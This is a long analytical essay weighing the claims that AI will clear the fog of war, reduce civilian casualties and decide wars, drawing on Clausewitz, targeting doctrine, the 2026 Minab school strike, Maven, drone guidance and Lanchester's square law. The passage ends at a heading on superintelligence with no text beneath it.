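# Can AI lift the fog of war and spare civilians? The case for and against AI as a decisive military technology

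## Fog of war, precision and what AI does in targeting

The fog of war is the uncertainty that commanders face about their own forces, the enemy's forces and the enemy's intentions. Armies have long tried to reduce it with scouts, spies, aircraft and satellites. Over the past decade they have added artificial intelligence (AI), here meaning software that learns from data to do tasks such as spotting vehicles in drone video or recommending targets to the officers who decide what to strike. Some soldiers, officials and technologists expect AI to show commanders the battlefield clearly, confine strikes to the right people and win wars quickly. Sceptics reply that opponents will preserve the uncertainty by hiding and deceiving, that armies often use greater accuracy to carry out more strikes, and that good targeting does not win wars by itself.

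Both sides take their terms from the nineteenth-century Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, the law of war and military targeting manuals.

### Fog and friction

Carl von Clausewitz, a general who fought in the wars against Napoleon, left his main book, *On War*, unfinished when he died in 1831. In it he described commanders planning in "a mere twilight", where things look unnatural and larger than they are, as they do in fog or moonlight. He never used the exact phrase "fog of war". In 1896 a British colonel, Lonsdale Hale, defined it as the ignorance commanders often have of the real strength and position of both their foes and their friends.

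The fog of war includes wrong information as well as missing information. Clausewitz thought that most reports in war are false and that fear multiplies the falsehoods. He also noticed that new reports can leave a commander less sure than before, because they arrive one at a time and each unsettles the plan without quite overturning it, so the commander hesitates. That observation counts against the expectation that a larger flow of data will settle doubts.

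Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the accidents, errors and delays that make simple things hard. He gives the example of a traveller who expects to cover two more stages of a journey before nightfall. The traveller finds no fresh horses at the second-to-last station, then meets hills, bad roads and a dark night, and is glad to find any bed at all. An army meets such troubles everywhere at once, because it consists of individuals and even the least important of them can hold up a battalion. Rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. Clausewitz compared action in war to walking in water, where the most natural movement becomes difficult.

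Clausewitz counted the difficulty of seeing things correctly among the greatest sources of friction, and in *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, a short chapter of *On War*, he grouped danger, exertion, information and friction together as "general friction". Fog and friction therefore overlap, but removing the fog would not remove all the friction. A commander with a perfect map still has tired crews and broken trucks. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, a 2024 article in *Naval War College Review*, argues that sensors, networks and computing seem to reduce some kinds of friction while amplifying others and perhaps adding new ones.

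Some friction is caused by the enemy. *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (Garard, 2023) describes the pencil notes that John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and military theorist, left in his copy of *On War*. Boyd complained that Clausewitz wrote about overcoming one's own friction but never about magnifying the adversary's. Clausewitz did insist that war involves a "living reaction", an opponent who responds to each move and so disrupts any regular plan. Boyd's point goes further, since it implies that one side can deliberately confuse the other.

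### Four kinds of uncertainty

A commander may be uncertain about where things are, what they are, what the enemy intends or what a strike will achieve. More data helps a great deal with locating things and often helps with identifying them. It helps much less with judging the enemy's intent, and only partly with predicting the effects of a strike.

A target's location is the easiest thing to establish because it is a physical fact that a sensor can record. A satellite or drone can detect a launcher, but the recorded location is out of date once the launcher moves. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on targeting, treats mobility as a property that makes information about a target perishable, and includes camouflage and control of radio emissions among an enemy's countermeasures. Frequent observation helps with movement but works less well against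 decoys, because a sensor can record a decoy's location correctly without showing that it is a decoy.

Identifying an object depends on knowing what it is used for, which a camera records only indirectly. A truck, for example, may carry rockets or flour. Data helps if it is recent and of the right kind. A week of watching who enters and leaves a building can show what it is used for when ten more photographs of its roof would not.

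Intent is even harder to determine. Sensors can show preparations, such as fuel trucks moving forward, but the enemy commander may not have decided yet, may change course on seeing the response, or may have staged the preparations to deceive observers. Clausewitz argued that theory becomes more difficult as its subject moves from material results to motives and will. He was writing about rules for generals, but the same applies to interpreting data.

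The effects of a strike become harder to predict the further along the chain of consequences one looks. Engineers can estimate the physical damage quite well. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe models that predict it from the target's size, shape and hardness and the weapon's angle and altitude of delivery. For the effect on the system the target belongs to, their manual has analysts ask how much "cushion" the system has (idle capacity that can absorb a loss), what reserves it can draw on, and how long repairs would take. People's reactions are harder still to predict. In the manual's example, repeated strikes kill fighters, the deaths demoralise the survivors, and the survivors may then surrender in large numbers. But survivors may also respond by fighting harder.

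### Precision and discrimination

Precision is how close a weapon lands to its aimpoint, and it depends mostly on the weapon and its guidance. Engineers usually express it as circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the aimpoint inside which half of the weapons will fall. Discrimination is how well the attacker separates lawful targets from civilians and civilian objects, and it depends on the intelligence used to choose the aimpoint.

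The aimpoint for a guided bomb or missile is normally a set of coordinates. In American practice, a certified analyst measures the point in three dimensions. The coordinates do not show who is inside a targeted building.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, a US cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports the preliminary assessment of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. According to that assessment, the command's intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. If that is correct, the strike resulted from an error in the maps rather than in the missile's guidance, and a more accurate missile would still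 have hit the school.

AI's role at Minab is unclear. According to Klare's summary of the assessment, the school was on an AI-generated target list that people had not adequately supervised, while officials told *The New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. The distinction between precision and discrimination holds whichever account is correct.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

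Three rules of the law of war govern whom an army may attack and how.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. An object counts as military if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage, so a bridge can qualify one month and not the next. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

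Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The law provides no formula for weighing the two. The test is what a reasonable commander would have expected beforehand, given the information available, so the death toll alone does not show whether an attack complied with the rule.

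The duty to take precautions requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that limit civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances allow, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong. Timing alone can greatly change the expected harm. In a teaching slide by Van Hoofstat (2017), the casualty estimate for an example target, a headquarters in Tripoli, is "D:250, N:12", apparently 250 people by day and 12 by night, and the slide permits an attack only at night.

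States do not all word this duty the same way. In its targeting doctrine, NATO (2016) tells commanders to choose the target with the least risk of collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians and their property) when several targets offer a similar advantage. The United States entered a reservation to the paragraph containing this instruction, as drafted.

### The targeting cycle and where AI enters it

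Targeting means choosing targets and matching weapons to them. Staffs plan some strikes days or weeks ahead, against places they already know about, and others within the current day, against targets that appear without warning. The steps are much the same in both cases, but staffs have less time to check the targets that appear without warning.

In targeting, "AI" refers to very different systems. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that military debate should avoid the word as far as possible, because a criticism of one type of system often doesn't apply to another. For example, facial recognition may do worse on some ethnic groups, while software that transcribes intercepted speech may misread a harmless local expression as suspicious.

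The Maven Smart System, an American decision-support system from Palantir, now combines several types of AI. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort through drone footage. The system gathers data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems.

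The targeting cycle starts with finding possible targets. Drones, satellites, radars and listening posts collect far more than analysts can watch, so computer vision software screens the images first. Developers train it on large numbers of example images until it can mark likely vehicles or structures in new ones. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how an American army corps developed Maven, describes software that highlights images for analysts to review. Weather was one of Clausewitz's examples of friction, and the study recounts how soldiers saw an algorithm's performance drop as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it.

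Next the staff must identify what they have found. The Joint Chiefs call this positive identification, and it relies on observed characteristics such as appearance or electronic signals. AI helps by combining sensor feeds. If a camera shows a truck, a radar tracks its route and a radio intercept comes from the same spot, software that matches all three can support a firmer judgement than any one of them. In the Iran campaign, according to Klare, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. Agreement between feeds is weaker evidence when they all rely on the same old map. Some systems assess people instead of objects. Israel's Lavender, as Wood and colleagues describe it, gives individuals a risk score based on patterns such as their phone contacts and frequent changes of address.

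Vetting is a check that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current, and American doctrine makes it optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that the commander thinks staff may have mischaracterised or that may serve both military and civilian purposes, because vetting everything would overload the intelligence agencies. An unfavourable result does not bar the commander from striking. Candidate targets then go through validation, a check that they fit the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies, but it does not protect a school that the records still show as a barracks.

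Language models, which learn from large amounts of text and generate text, can speed up the reading that targeting requires. Companies advertise them for writing briefings and drafting reports. One firm, Primer, says its software can take intercepted Russian speech, remove music and interference, translate what remains and summarize it in bullet points. That saves analysts hours, but a summary of an outdated report is still outdated, and even a fluent one may omit the date or the uncertainty that would have prompted someone to check again.

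Once they have a target, the staff choose a weapon and prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm the strike will cause. Trained and certified personnel normally make this forecast. AI, at least in Klare's account of Maven, helps determine which unit is best placed to strike, from what direction and with which munition, and these choices feed into the estimate. The staff base the estimate on the existing identification of the target. If they believe a building's occupants are soldiers, they will not count them as civilians in the forecast, however careful the arithmetic.

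A commander then approves, rejects or amends the proposed list. The Joint Chiefs' manual forbids deciding by numbers alone where civilians may die, and targets whose expected collateral damage exceeds a set threshold go up to the secretary of defence or the president. The commander still makes the decision, but software now does much of the sorting beforehand. In late 2024 the Pentagon added Claude, Anthropic's language model, to Maven. Klare reports that users could generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. Maven also sends the request for approval up the chain of command. By May 2026 the Pentagon had barred Anthropic from military work, after the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had recruited OpenAI and others.

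During the strike itself, AI can steer the weapon. Radio jamming often cuts the link between a small drone and its pilot in the last stretch of flight, and "last mile" guidance lets the drone stay on target without the pilot. Wood and colleagues cite a module from the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones, which the company says also copes with moving targets. This guidance mainly improves precision, since a person has already picked the target. When the software makes the final selection itself, discrimination also depends on the software, so its training matters a good deal. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile uses an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals a little over nine hours of film at cinema speed and question whether it is enough, though they accept that the developers probably chose the frames with care.

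The last step is to assess whether the strike hit, what it damaged and whether to attack again. Maven stores damage reports, and with a language model attached it can review them and produce a new target list within minutes. A mistake in the assessment can then pass straight into the next list. Drone footage can confirm that a roof has collapsed, but it is much harder to tell from above whether the enemy's command system has stopped working.

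### Revolutions in military affairs

All of this makes a familiar job faster, but people who expect AI to decide wars usually have something larger in mind, which defence analysts call a "revolution in military affairs". CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, defines it as a new combination of operational innovation and organisational change, often driven by technology, that makes previous means of fighting obsolete. The idea grew out of Soviet writing in the 1980s, when theorists feared that American sensors and precision weapons, working together, would cancel the Soviet advantage in troop numbers in Europe. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, turned their concern into a general framework for comparing such changes.

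The framework has four components: technology must change, and armed forces must build it into usable military systems, find new ways to operate with those systems, and reorganise themselves to suit. Marshall held that technology makes a revolution possible, but that the revolution also requires new concepts and, in many cases, new organisations. CSET gives the example of the American and Japanese navies, which both had aircraft carriers and aircraft that were advanced for their time. The Americans gained the advantage because of how they organised and used them. By this standard, a headquarters that runs its old targeting cycle ten times faster has new technology and new systems, but may still lack new ways of operating and a new organisation. Enthusiasts have announced revolutions before, most loudly after the 1991 Gulf War.

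Arguments about military AI tend to combine three claims. The first is that AI reduces uncertainty in war. This needs to be tested separately for location, identity, intent and effect, against an enemy who is trying to preserve that uncertainty. The second is that AI reduces civilian harm, which does not follow from the first because an army that finds more targets can also strike more of them. The third is that AI decides wars, but an army could reduce uncertainty and spare civilians and still fail to make its opponent give up.

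## The case that AI will clear the fog and spare civilians

Marc Andreessen, who created the first widely used web browser and co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a manifesto in June 2023 on how AI would improve nearly everything, including war. He expected everyone, including political leaders, to have an AI assistant. Shin (2023), in *3 reasons why VC billionaire Marc Andreessen thinks ‘A.I. is quite possibly…’*, reports his claim that AI could lower wartime death rates through better tactical moves, "minimizing risk, error, and unnecessary bloodshed". The reasoning is that leaders at war make terrible mistakes because they lack information and time, so better advice should mean fewer deaths. But wartime death rates include soldiers as well as civilians, and good tactical advice can also help a commander kill more people.

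In *No Man Left Behind*, Penny, Oliver and Chen (2026), three investors at Andreessen's firm, imagine refighting the 1945 American invasion of Iwo Jima without the fog of war. In the real battle, Marines died on the beaches because commanders wrongly believed that their bombardment had destroyed most of the Japanese defences. In the imagined one, small drones watch the island for weeks, and AI locates every tunnel entrance and hidden gun from its sound, heat and pattern of use. The software marks a target as destroyed only after confirming it, and a small team then takes the airfields without a beach landing. The scenario assumes near-perfect information without arguing for it, and it has the Japanese defend the island exactly as they did in 1945. It is also about saving soldiers and includes no civilians.

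### Arkin, Work and Lewis

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes a more careful argument about civilians, starting from how badly soldiers often behave. *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* lists reasons why war crimes persist, such as revenge for heavy losses, poor training, unclear orders and contempt for the enemy. He argues that a robot would have no fear, anger or need to protect itself, so it could hold fire when unsure of a target, where a frightened soldier might shoot first. He expects better sensors to let robots "pierce the fog of war" more effectively than people can. He adds that robots working beside soldiers could record violations, and that soldiers might behave better knowing this.

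Arkin also wants to avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He cites as an example the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board.

Arkin would require a robot to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, but not perfectly. He thinks engineers can meet this standard, "but not soon and not easily". His laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation, and he said two hard problems remained: telling targets apart on the spot and recognising fighters who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. He would limit these weapons to specialised missions such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, and he has supported a moratorium until the technology meets international standards.

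Robert Work, who as deputy defence secretary signed the 2017 memo creating Project Maven, argued for a duty to investigate autonomous weapons, which is much weaker than a duty to deploy them. In January 2021, when he was vice-chair of a government-appointed commission on AI, *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) reported his view that such weapons should make fewer mistakes than people and that "it is a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty banning these weapons, holds that people must judge proportionality and answer for war crimes, and fewer mistakes would not by themselves meet that objection.

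Work set out his reasons a few months later in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS. He thought AI could reduce misidentification, which caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. He limited the claim to certain domains, such as air defence and air combat. He too used the *Vincennes* as an example, but blamed overload. The ship's commanders were handling threats from aircraft and gunboats at once, and he thought software that combined the data might have helped. The example is awkward because the ship already carried Aegis, a highly automated air-defence system. Work also warned commanders against expecting too much from AI, which he called brittle in unexpected circumstances. He suggested giving them an AI adviser, comparable to a military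 lawyer, who would raise concerns about collateral damage (*Artificial Intelligence Advocate Could Help Commanders in Battle*, USNI News, 2021).

Larry Lewis, of the American research organisation CNA, makes an argument that doesn't depend on autonomous weapons. Diplomats had spent years asking whether AI weapons would be indiscriminate. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) asked how AI could help armies meet their duty to take precautions. They think it suits narrow, well-defined problems. They say software could plausibly detect a person walking into a camera's view, but is a poor choice for redesigning a whole operation so that troops never have to bomb a town.

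### How software could prevent a mistaken strike

Software can read far more than analysts can. During a 2017 US Army exercise, a team searching Facebook, Snapchat and Tinder found information that let a brigade steer its lead battalion around an ambush. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) proposes using the same kind of analysis to look for risks to civilians when planning an operation. But the exercise protected soldiers, and civilians may be harder to find this way because a family hiding in a building without power may post nothing.

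Software could also detect that a site has changed since planners last studied it. A collateral damage estimate describes a site at one moment, and the strike may come weeks later. Lewis and Ilachinski found no standard process for checking whether anything had changed before the strike. They propose comparing the images used for the estimate with the latest ones and flagging differences, such as extra vehicles beside a building. Adding news reports and local records could show that a site's use has changed. In *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, a 2026 blog post, benvanroo argues that such a check would probably have caught the error at Minab. A similar comparison could reveal that a drone crew has lost the vehicle it was following and unknowingly picked up a civilian one.

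Drone operators can also miss people who enter the strike area late. Operators often zoom in just before firing, so they may not see a passer-by until it is too late to abort or steer the weapon away. Forces in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view before deciding whether to fire. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest using software to monitor the surrounding area continuously and alert operators when someone appears. The alert would help only if it came early enough for them to abort the strike or divert the weapon.

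No-strike lists go out of date, and software could help keep them current by finding protected sites they omit. Sites marked with a red cross or red crescent are the easiest to recognise. An operator may miss these emblems on an infrared sensor that shows colours poorly, and Australia's armed forces have field-tested software to detect them. Because a site can lose its protection and fighters can misuse the emblem, the software would alert a person and leave the decision to them. Schools and homes are harder to recognise because they often have no such marking.

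Better accuracy also allows a smaller weapon, because a bomb that lands within a few feet of its target needs less explosive. Half of the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets, by Work's figures, and the air force compensated by sending up to 1,000 bombers at a time. Software could help planners choose a weapon by modelling the damage to nearby buildings. Pilots already make such judgements by eye. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Houston Cantwell, an F-16 pilot who was escorting a convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 when it came under fire from a town. He could lawfully have dropped 500-pound bombs, but he held off because he expected them to destroy neighbouring buildings too. A gunship took out the firing positions about 15 minutes later.

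Cantwell's choice also showed what soldiers call tactical patience, taking time to check when the situation allows it. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. The crew moved to get a better angle and saw that the two people were children. An uncrewed aircraft could wait longer or fly closer without endangering a pilot, which is Arkin's point about self-preservation.

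However, commanders can also rush a strike when no pilot is at risk, because they fear for other people. On 29 August 2021, an American drone struck a car in Kabul because commanders believed its driver was about to bomb the airport, where an evacuation was under way. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, including children.

Lewis and Ilachinski apply their ideas to the Kabul strike. Software could have warned of people near the car, paused the attack, and given weight to the car's earlier stop at a humanitarian organisation. American analysts record visits to suspected enemy sites, but had no similar process for visits that suggest someone is harmless. The diagnosis is reasonable, but it was made with hindsight. A proper test would also count how often the same alarms would have gone off before justified strikes, because crews learn to ignore an alarm that is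 usually wrong.

### A tool that checks for civilians

Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, has built a tool called Collateral Concern Check, which searches within a chosen distance of a proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and housing. It always checks the no-strike list, and users can add other data. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the company suggests phone locations, recent photographs and material from aid groups, much of it in PDFs, videos or social media posts that a targeting team has no time to review. The search is a simple lookup, but a related program, Target Workbench, uses AI to scan this material for signs of civilians. A targeting officer accepts or rejects each finding, and the accepted ones can go into the collateral check.

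The user decides how wide an area to search, which extra data to include and how many times to run the check. Careful staff could learn a lot from it, while hurried staff could check only a small area against an old list. Palantir has demonstrated the software at an AI expo in Washington, but a demonstration can't show whether fewer civilians die when an army uses it.

Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, thinks AI could help armies reduce civilian harm, for example by modelling more accurately how a weapon would damage water or power systems given local terrain and building materials. But she wants people to remain accountable, and she sees a tension between the speed AI offers and the time it takes to assess who lives around a target.

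David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, likes the tools partly because they could speed up approvals. In 2015 planners told him that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because some strikes had to be certain to cause no collateral damage. The tools can therefore speed up some strikes as well as stop others. But Deptula doubts he would use them in a war with China, where he expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. If other commanders agree, the software won't be used in the kind of war where, a defence official told the magazine, speed would put civilians at much higher risk.

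### The LUCAS drone

Csernatoni (2026) writes in *The Fog of AI War* that the American attack drone LUCAS is more precise and less harmful to civilians than Iran's Shahed-136, because it recognises objects by sight instead of relying on fixed satellite coordinates. LUCAS is a cheap drone that destroys itself on impact. Its makers modelled it on the Shahed, and Defense One (2026) reported its first use in combat during the February 2026 strikes on Iran. Csernatoni's essay is mostly a warning about AI in war, so she has no obvious motive to exaggerate the drone's benefits, but she offers no casualty figures or source for the comparison.

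The claim is plausible because a drone that can recognise its target could correct for bad coordinates, whereas the basic Shahed attacks fixed targets that its crew programs before launch, according to The War Zone's *U.S. military has used long range kamikaze drones in combat*. CAPSS (2026), an Indian air-power research centre, lists satellite navigation among LUCAS's guidance systems, so vision seems to supplement coordinates, not replace them. CAPSS also puts the drone's payload at 18 kilograms, while the Shahed's warhead weighs 40. If LUCAS does kill fewer civilians, the smaller warhead may explain part of the difference, and so may the targets each side picks. Vision guidance does not guarantee that civilians will be spared. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that a Russian drone with experimental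 AI targeting killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026.

### The premises of the argument

The optimists disagree about which machines they want, but their argument that AI will reduce civilian deaths requires roughly the following premises. All except the last are empirical, so evidence could show that they are false.

1. Mistakes cause much of the civilian harm in war. Lewis and Ilachinski found that most of the accidental harm they reviewed was unanticipated, but they did not set out to measure deliberate attacks on civilians.
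2. Information that would have prevented many of those mistakes was available in time.
3. AI can supply that information in combat, against an enemy who hides and deceives, without too many false alarms. Arkin's robots must also act on it better than soldiers would.
4. Commanders will respond to a warning by waiting, changing weapons or cancelling the strike.
5. Armies will buy the protective tools and use them. Lewis and Ilachinski doubted this, since they saw no military seeking equipment for its value in sparing civilians.
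6. Armies will not carry out so many extra strikes that they cancel the gain from each safer one. Benvanroo, who wants more AI in targeting, concedes that they might.
7. Armies ought to use any feasible means of sparing civilians. This is a moral claim, and the duty to take precautions gives it legal backing.

Benvanroo proposes giving analysts old target files, with and without AI, and comparing how often they catch outdated intelligence and overlook civilians. This would be a good test of whether the information existed and whether AI could find it. It would reveal much less about how commanders behave under pressure or how many strikes they order, which only the records of real campaigns can show. One early record is discouraging, since Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that the first American uses of AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

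## The case that AI will decide wars

People who claim that AI will decide wars expect the side with better AI to beat an opponent with more troops, better tanks or stronger defences. The Pentagon has a similar hope. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, its AI Acceleration Strategy of 9 January 2026 aims to entrench American military dominance by quickly building AI into fighting, intelligence and administration.

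AI might decide wars in four ways: through faster decisions, a clearer view of the battlefield, large numbers of cheap and accurate weapons, or a lead in superintelligence big enough to disarm a rival. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms people in every field that matters to a state. In January 2026 seven researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, published a framework that helps in judging all four. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) divides war into "building block" competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

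### Speed

The fighter pilot John Boyd taught that the side that observes, decides and acts faster leaves its opponent responding to a situation that has already changed. Christian Brose applied a similar idea to AI in his 2019 essay *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*. He expected intelligent systems to greatly shorten the time between identifying a target and attacking it. He cited eastern Ukraine as an early sign, where from 2014 Russian rockets could hit troops minutes after a drone spotted them. Brose was head of strategy at Anduril, a company that sells autonomous weapons, so he had a commercial interest in the argument.

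Speed matters most around a threshold. If a rocket launcher stays in place for ten minutes after firing, a staff that needs 15 minutes to strike it will miss. Cutting that time to 12 minutes won't help, but cutting it to eight makes a hit possible. The launcher's crew can then respond by leaving after five minutes.

Headquarters can also gain from speed. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) found that small military staffs using AI agents produced more viable options than larger traditional staffs, and did so faster. It concluded that "tempo beats mass". NATO declared its own version of the Maven Smart System fully operational in August 2026, and Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) describes headquarters using it in exercises to improve their decision cycle. Faster planning in an exercise doesn't show that a staff would win a war.

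Paul Scharre takes the idea furthest in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book on AI and power. He likens machines that react faster than humans to gunslingers, for whom a split second decides who survives. He also expects AI to coordinate swarms, in which hundreds or thousands of machines move independently towards a shared goal. People can't do this in large groups, which is why a military squad has roughly seven to fourteen members and few sports put more than a dozen players from one team on the field. Scharre thinks swarming across a whole battlefield is probably decades away, if it happens at all.

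Speed can decide a war only if slow thinking is what holds the other side back. RAND found instead that command is limited mainly by information, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. Frontline units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't, and a faster computer at either end does not remove that gap. RAND therefore expects armies to keep "mission command", in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to reach them. The faster side would also need to destroy something vital before its opponent bought similar software. In a war that lasts years, an advantage of a few minutes could win many engagements without ending the war. Scharre adds that leaders could lose the ability to stop a war when they choose, which is a serious drawback in a technology that is supposed to bring quick victories.

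Chinese officers have their own version of the argument. Writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) divide military modernisation into mechanisation, "informatisation" (linking forces through computers and sensors) and "intelligentisation", in which AI takes over much of the analysis and command. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligentised warfare as on the horizon. Scharre quotes Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Army Command College, who predicts a battlefield "singularity" in which combat becomes too fast for the human brain and commanders must hand most decisions to machines. Chen's article shows what Chinese officers discuss, which may differ from what the PLA plans. The idea doesn't depend on superintelligence. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, judges that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that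 language models will lead to superintelligence.

### Sight

Brose also wrote that the world was becoming "one giant sensor". He expected thousands of small, cheap satellites to watch the whole earth, phones and other connected devices to add data, and AI to sort through it. He thought quantum sensors would eventually detect the air an aircraft displaces or the water a submarine pushes aside, leaving "nowhere to hide", but that those sensors were many years away.

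An army that can't hide loses the chance to surprise its enemy. Troops gathered for an attack become a target, and supply depots behind the front are no longer safe. If only one side could see this well, it could destroy the other's headquarters, depots and launchers in whatever order it chose.

But Brose tells American planners to expect that the enemy will also detect their forces everywhere and destroy large numbers of their weapons. When both sides can find each other's forces, the result depends more on which side can keep fighting despite its losses. He therefore wants the United States to rely less on a few aircraft carriers and fighter jets and more on swarms of small, expendable machines.

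Surveillance could decide a war only if one side kept its satellites and networks while the other lost them. That side would also need enough weapons, since an army with 1,000 missiles can make only limited use of a list of 10,000 targets. And its sensors would have to defeat concealment and deception, although RAND expects AI to also help the side that is hiding. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, a US Army War College article, Erik Davis (2025) doubts that the battlefield will ever be fully transparent, because bad weather, jamming and deception will persist. He still expects armies to find it extremely hard to gather a large force unseen.

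### Precise mass

For decades the Pentagon has preferred small numbers of excellent, expensive weapons. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, uses the term "precise mass" for large numbers of cheap weapons that are also accurate. *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) puts the price of an Iranian Shahed-136 drone at $20,000 to $50,000 and an advanced Patriot interceptor at about $4 million. Lockheed made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025, while Russia says it aims to build up to 1,000 of its version of the Shahed every day. Davis makes a similar comparison between short-range weapons. One Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 small attack drones, so even if nine in ten drones fail, the same money buys 13 hits.

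RAND supports the case for numbers with a formula from the First World War. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, modelled a battle in which each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it and how lethal each one is. If A and B are the numbers of aircraft on the two sides, and a and b are their lethality, side A loses aircraft at the rate bB and side B at the rate aA. It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. A side's fighting strength is therefore its lethality times the square of its numbers, and the stronger side wins. Numbers are squared because each extra aircraft adds firepower and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

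In the example ScienceBlog reports, 300 jets, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, meet 950 cheaper aircraft. The jets score 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the cheaper aircraft score 950² = 902,500, so the cheaper aircraft win. The square root of the difference gives about 304 survivors, which means they lose about 646 aircraft to destroy 300. ScienceBlog describes the better jet as killing nine enemies for every loss, but the nine compares how fast each aircraft kills. In this battle, the jets destroy about two aircraft for each one they lose.

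The side with the cheaper weapons might also spend less overall. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. If that ratio applied here, 950 robots would cost as much as 202 of the jets, about two-thirds of what the other side paid. Under the square law, a weapon nine times as lethal is worth only three times the price. At 4.7 times the price, it would need to be 22 times as lethal to break even.

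RAND doubts that anyone could achieve that against a capable opponent. It takes its nine-to-one ratio from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet faced the American P-51D Mustang, and suggests that this is probably close to the limit, though one pair of aircraft is weak evidence for that.

Small changes to the example reverse the result:

| Cheaper aircraft | Score against the jets' 810,000 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
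| 950 together | 902,500 | They win with 304 left |
| 900 together | 810,000 | The two sides destroy each other |
| 850 together | 722,500 | The jets win with 99 left |
| 950 in two waves of 475 | 225,625 for each wave | The jets win with 200 left |

The cheaper aircraft would lose if jamming or bad weather stopped a tenth of them on the way, and they would lose by more if they arrived in two groups. The law holds only if every aircraft can shoot at every enemy, fires continuously and switches at once from destroyed targets to survivors, if lethality stays the same, and if neither side retreats or gets reinforcements.

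Davis points out that missiles and drones break the assumption of continuous fire because they arrive in salvos, and defenders can shoot some of them down. Wayne Hughes, an American naval researcher, modelled such weapons differently, with damage depending on how far a salvo exceeds the defences. If a ship can stop 50 missiles, a salvo of 50 does no damage, but ten missiles from a salvo of 60 get through. A weaker but dispersed fleet can therefore destroy a stronger one by firing first. Hughes had set out to show that navies should have fewer, more capable ships, and found the opposite. Numbers are still an advantage in his model, but bunching forces together is dangerous. Davis concludes that troops should stay dispersed until they have suppressed the enemy's drones, and only then concentrate to take an objective.

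Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, think that large numbers of cheap drones could let the United States deter or defeat a major power that has bigger forces. It would have to build and replace drones faster than its opponent, and get enough of them through the defences. But precise mass is available to almost everyone. Horowitz and Kahn say it gives weak and powerful states alike new options, and they expect it to become as normal as the machine gun. The machine gun is a discouraging precedent. Scharre recounts that attackers crossing open ground faced about two shots per soldier in Napoleon's time and about 200 by 1916. Both sides had the new weapons, and the result was more than three years of deadlock.

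### A lead in superintelligence

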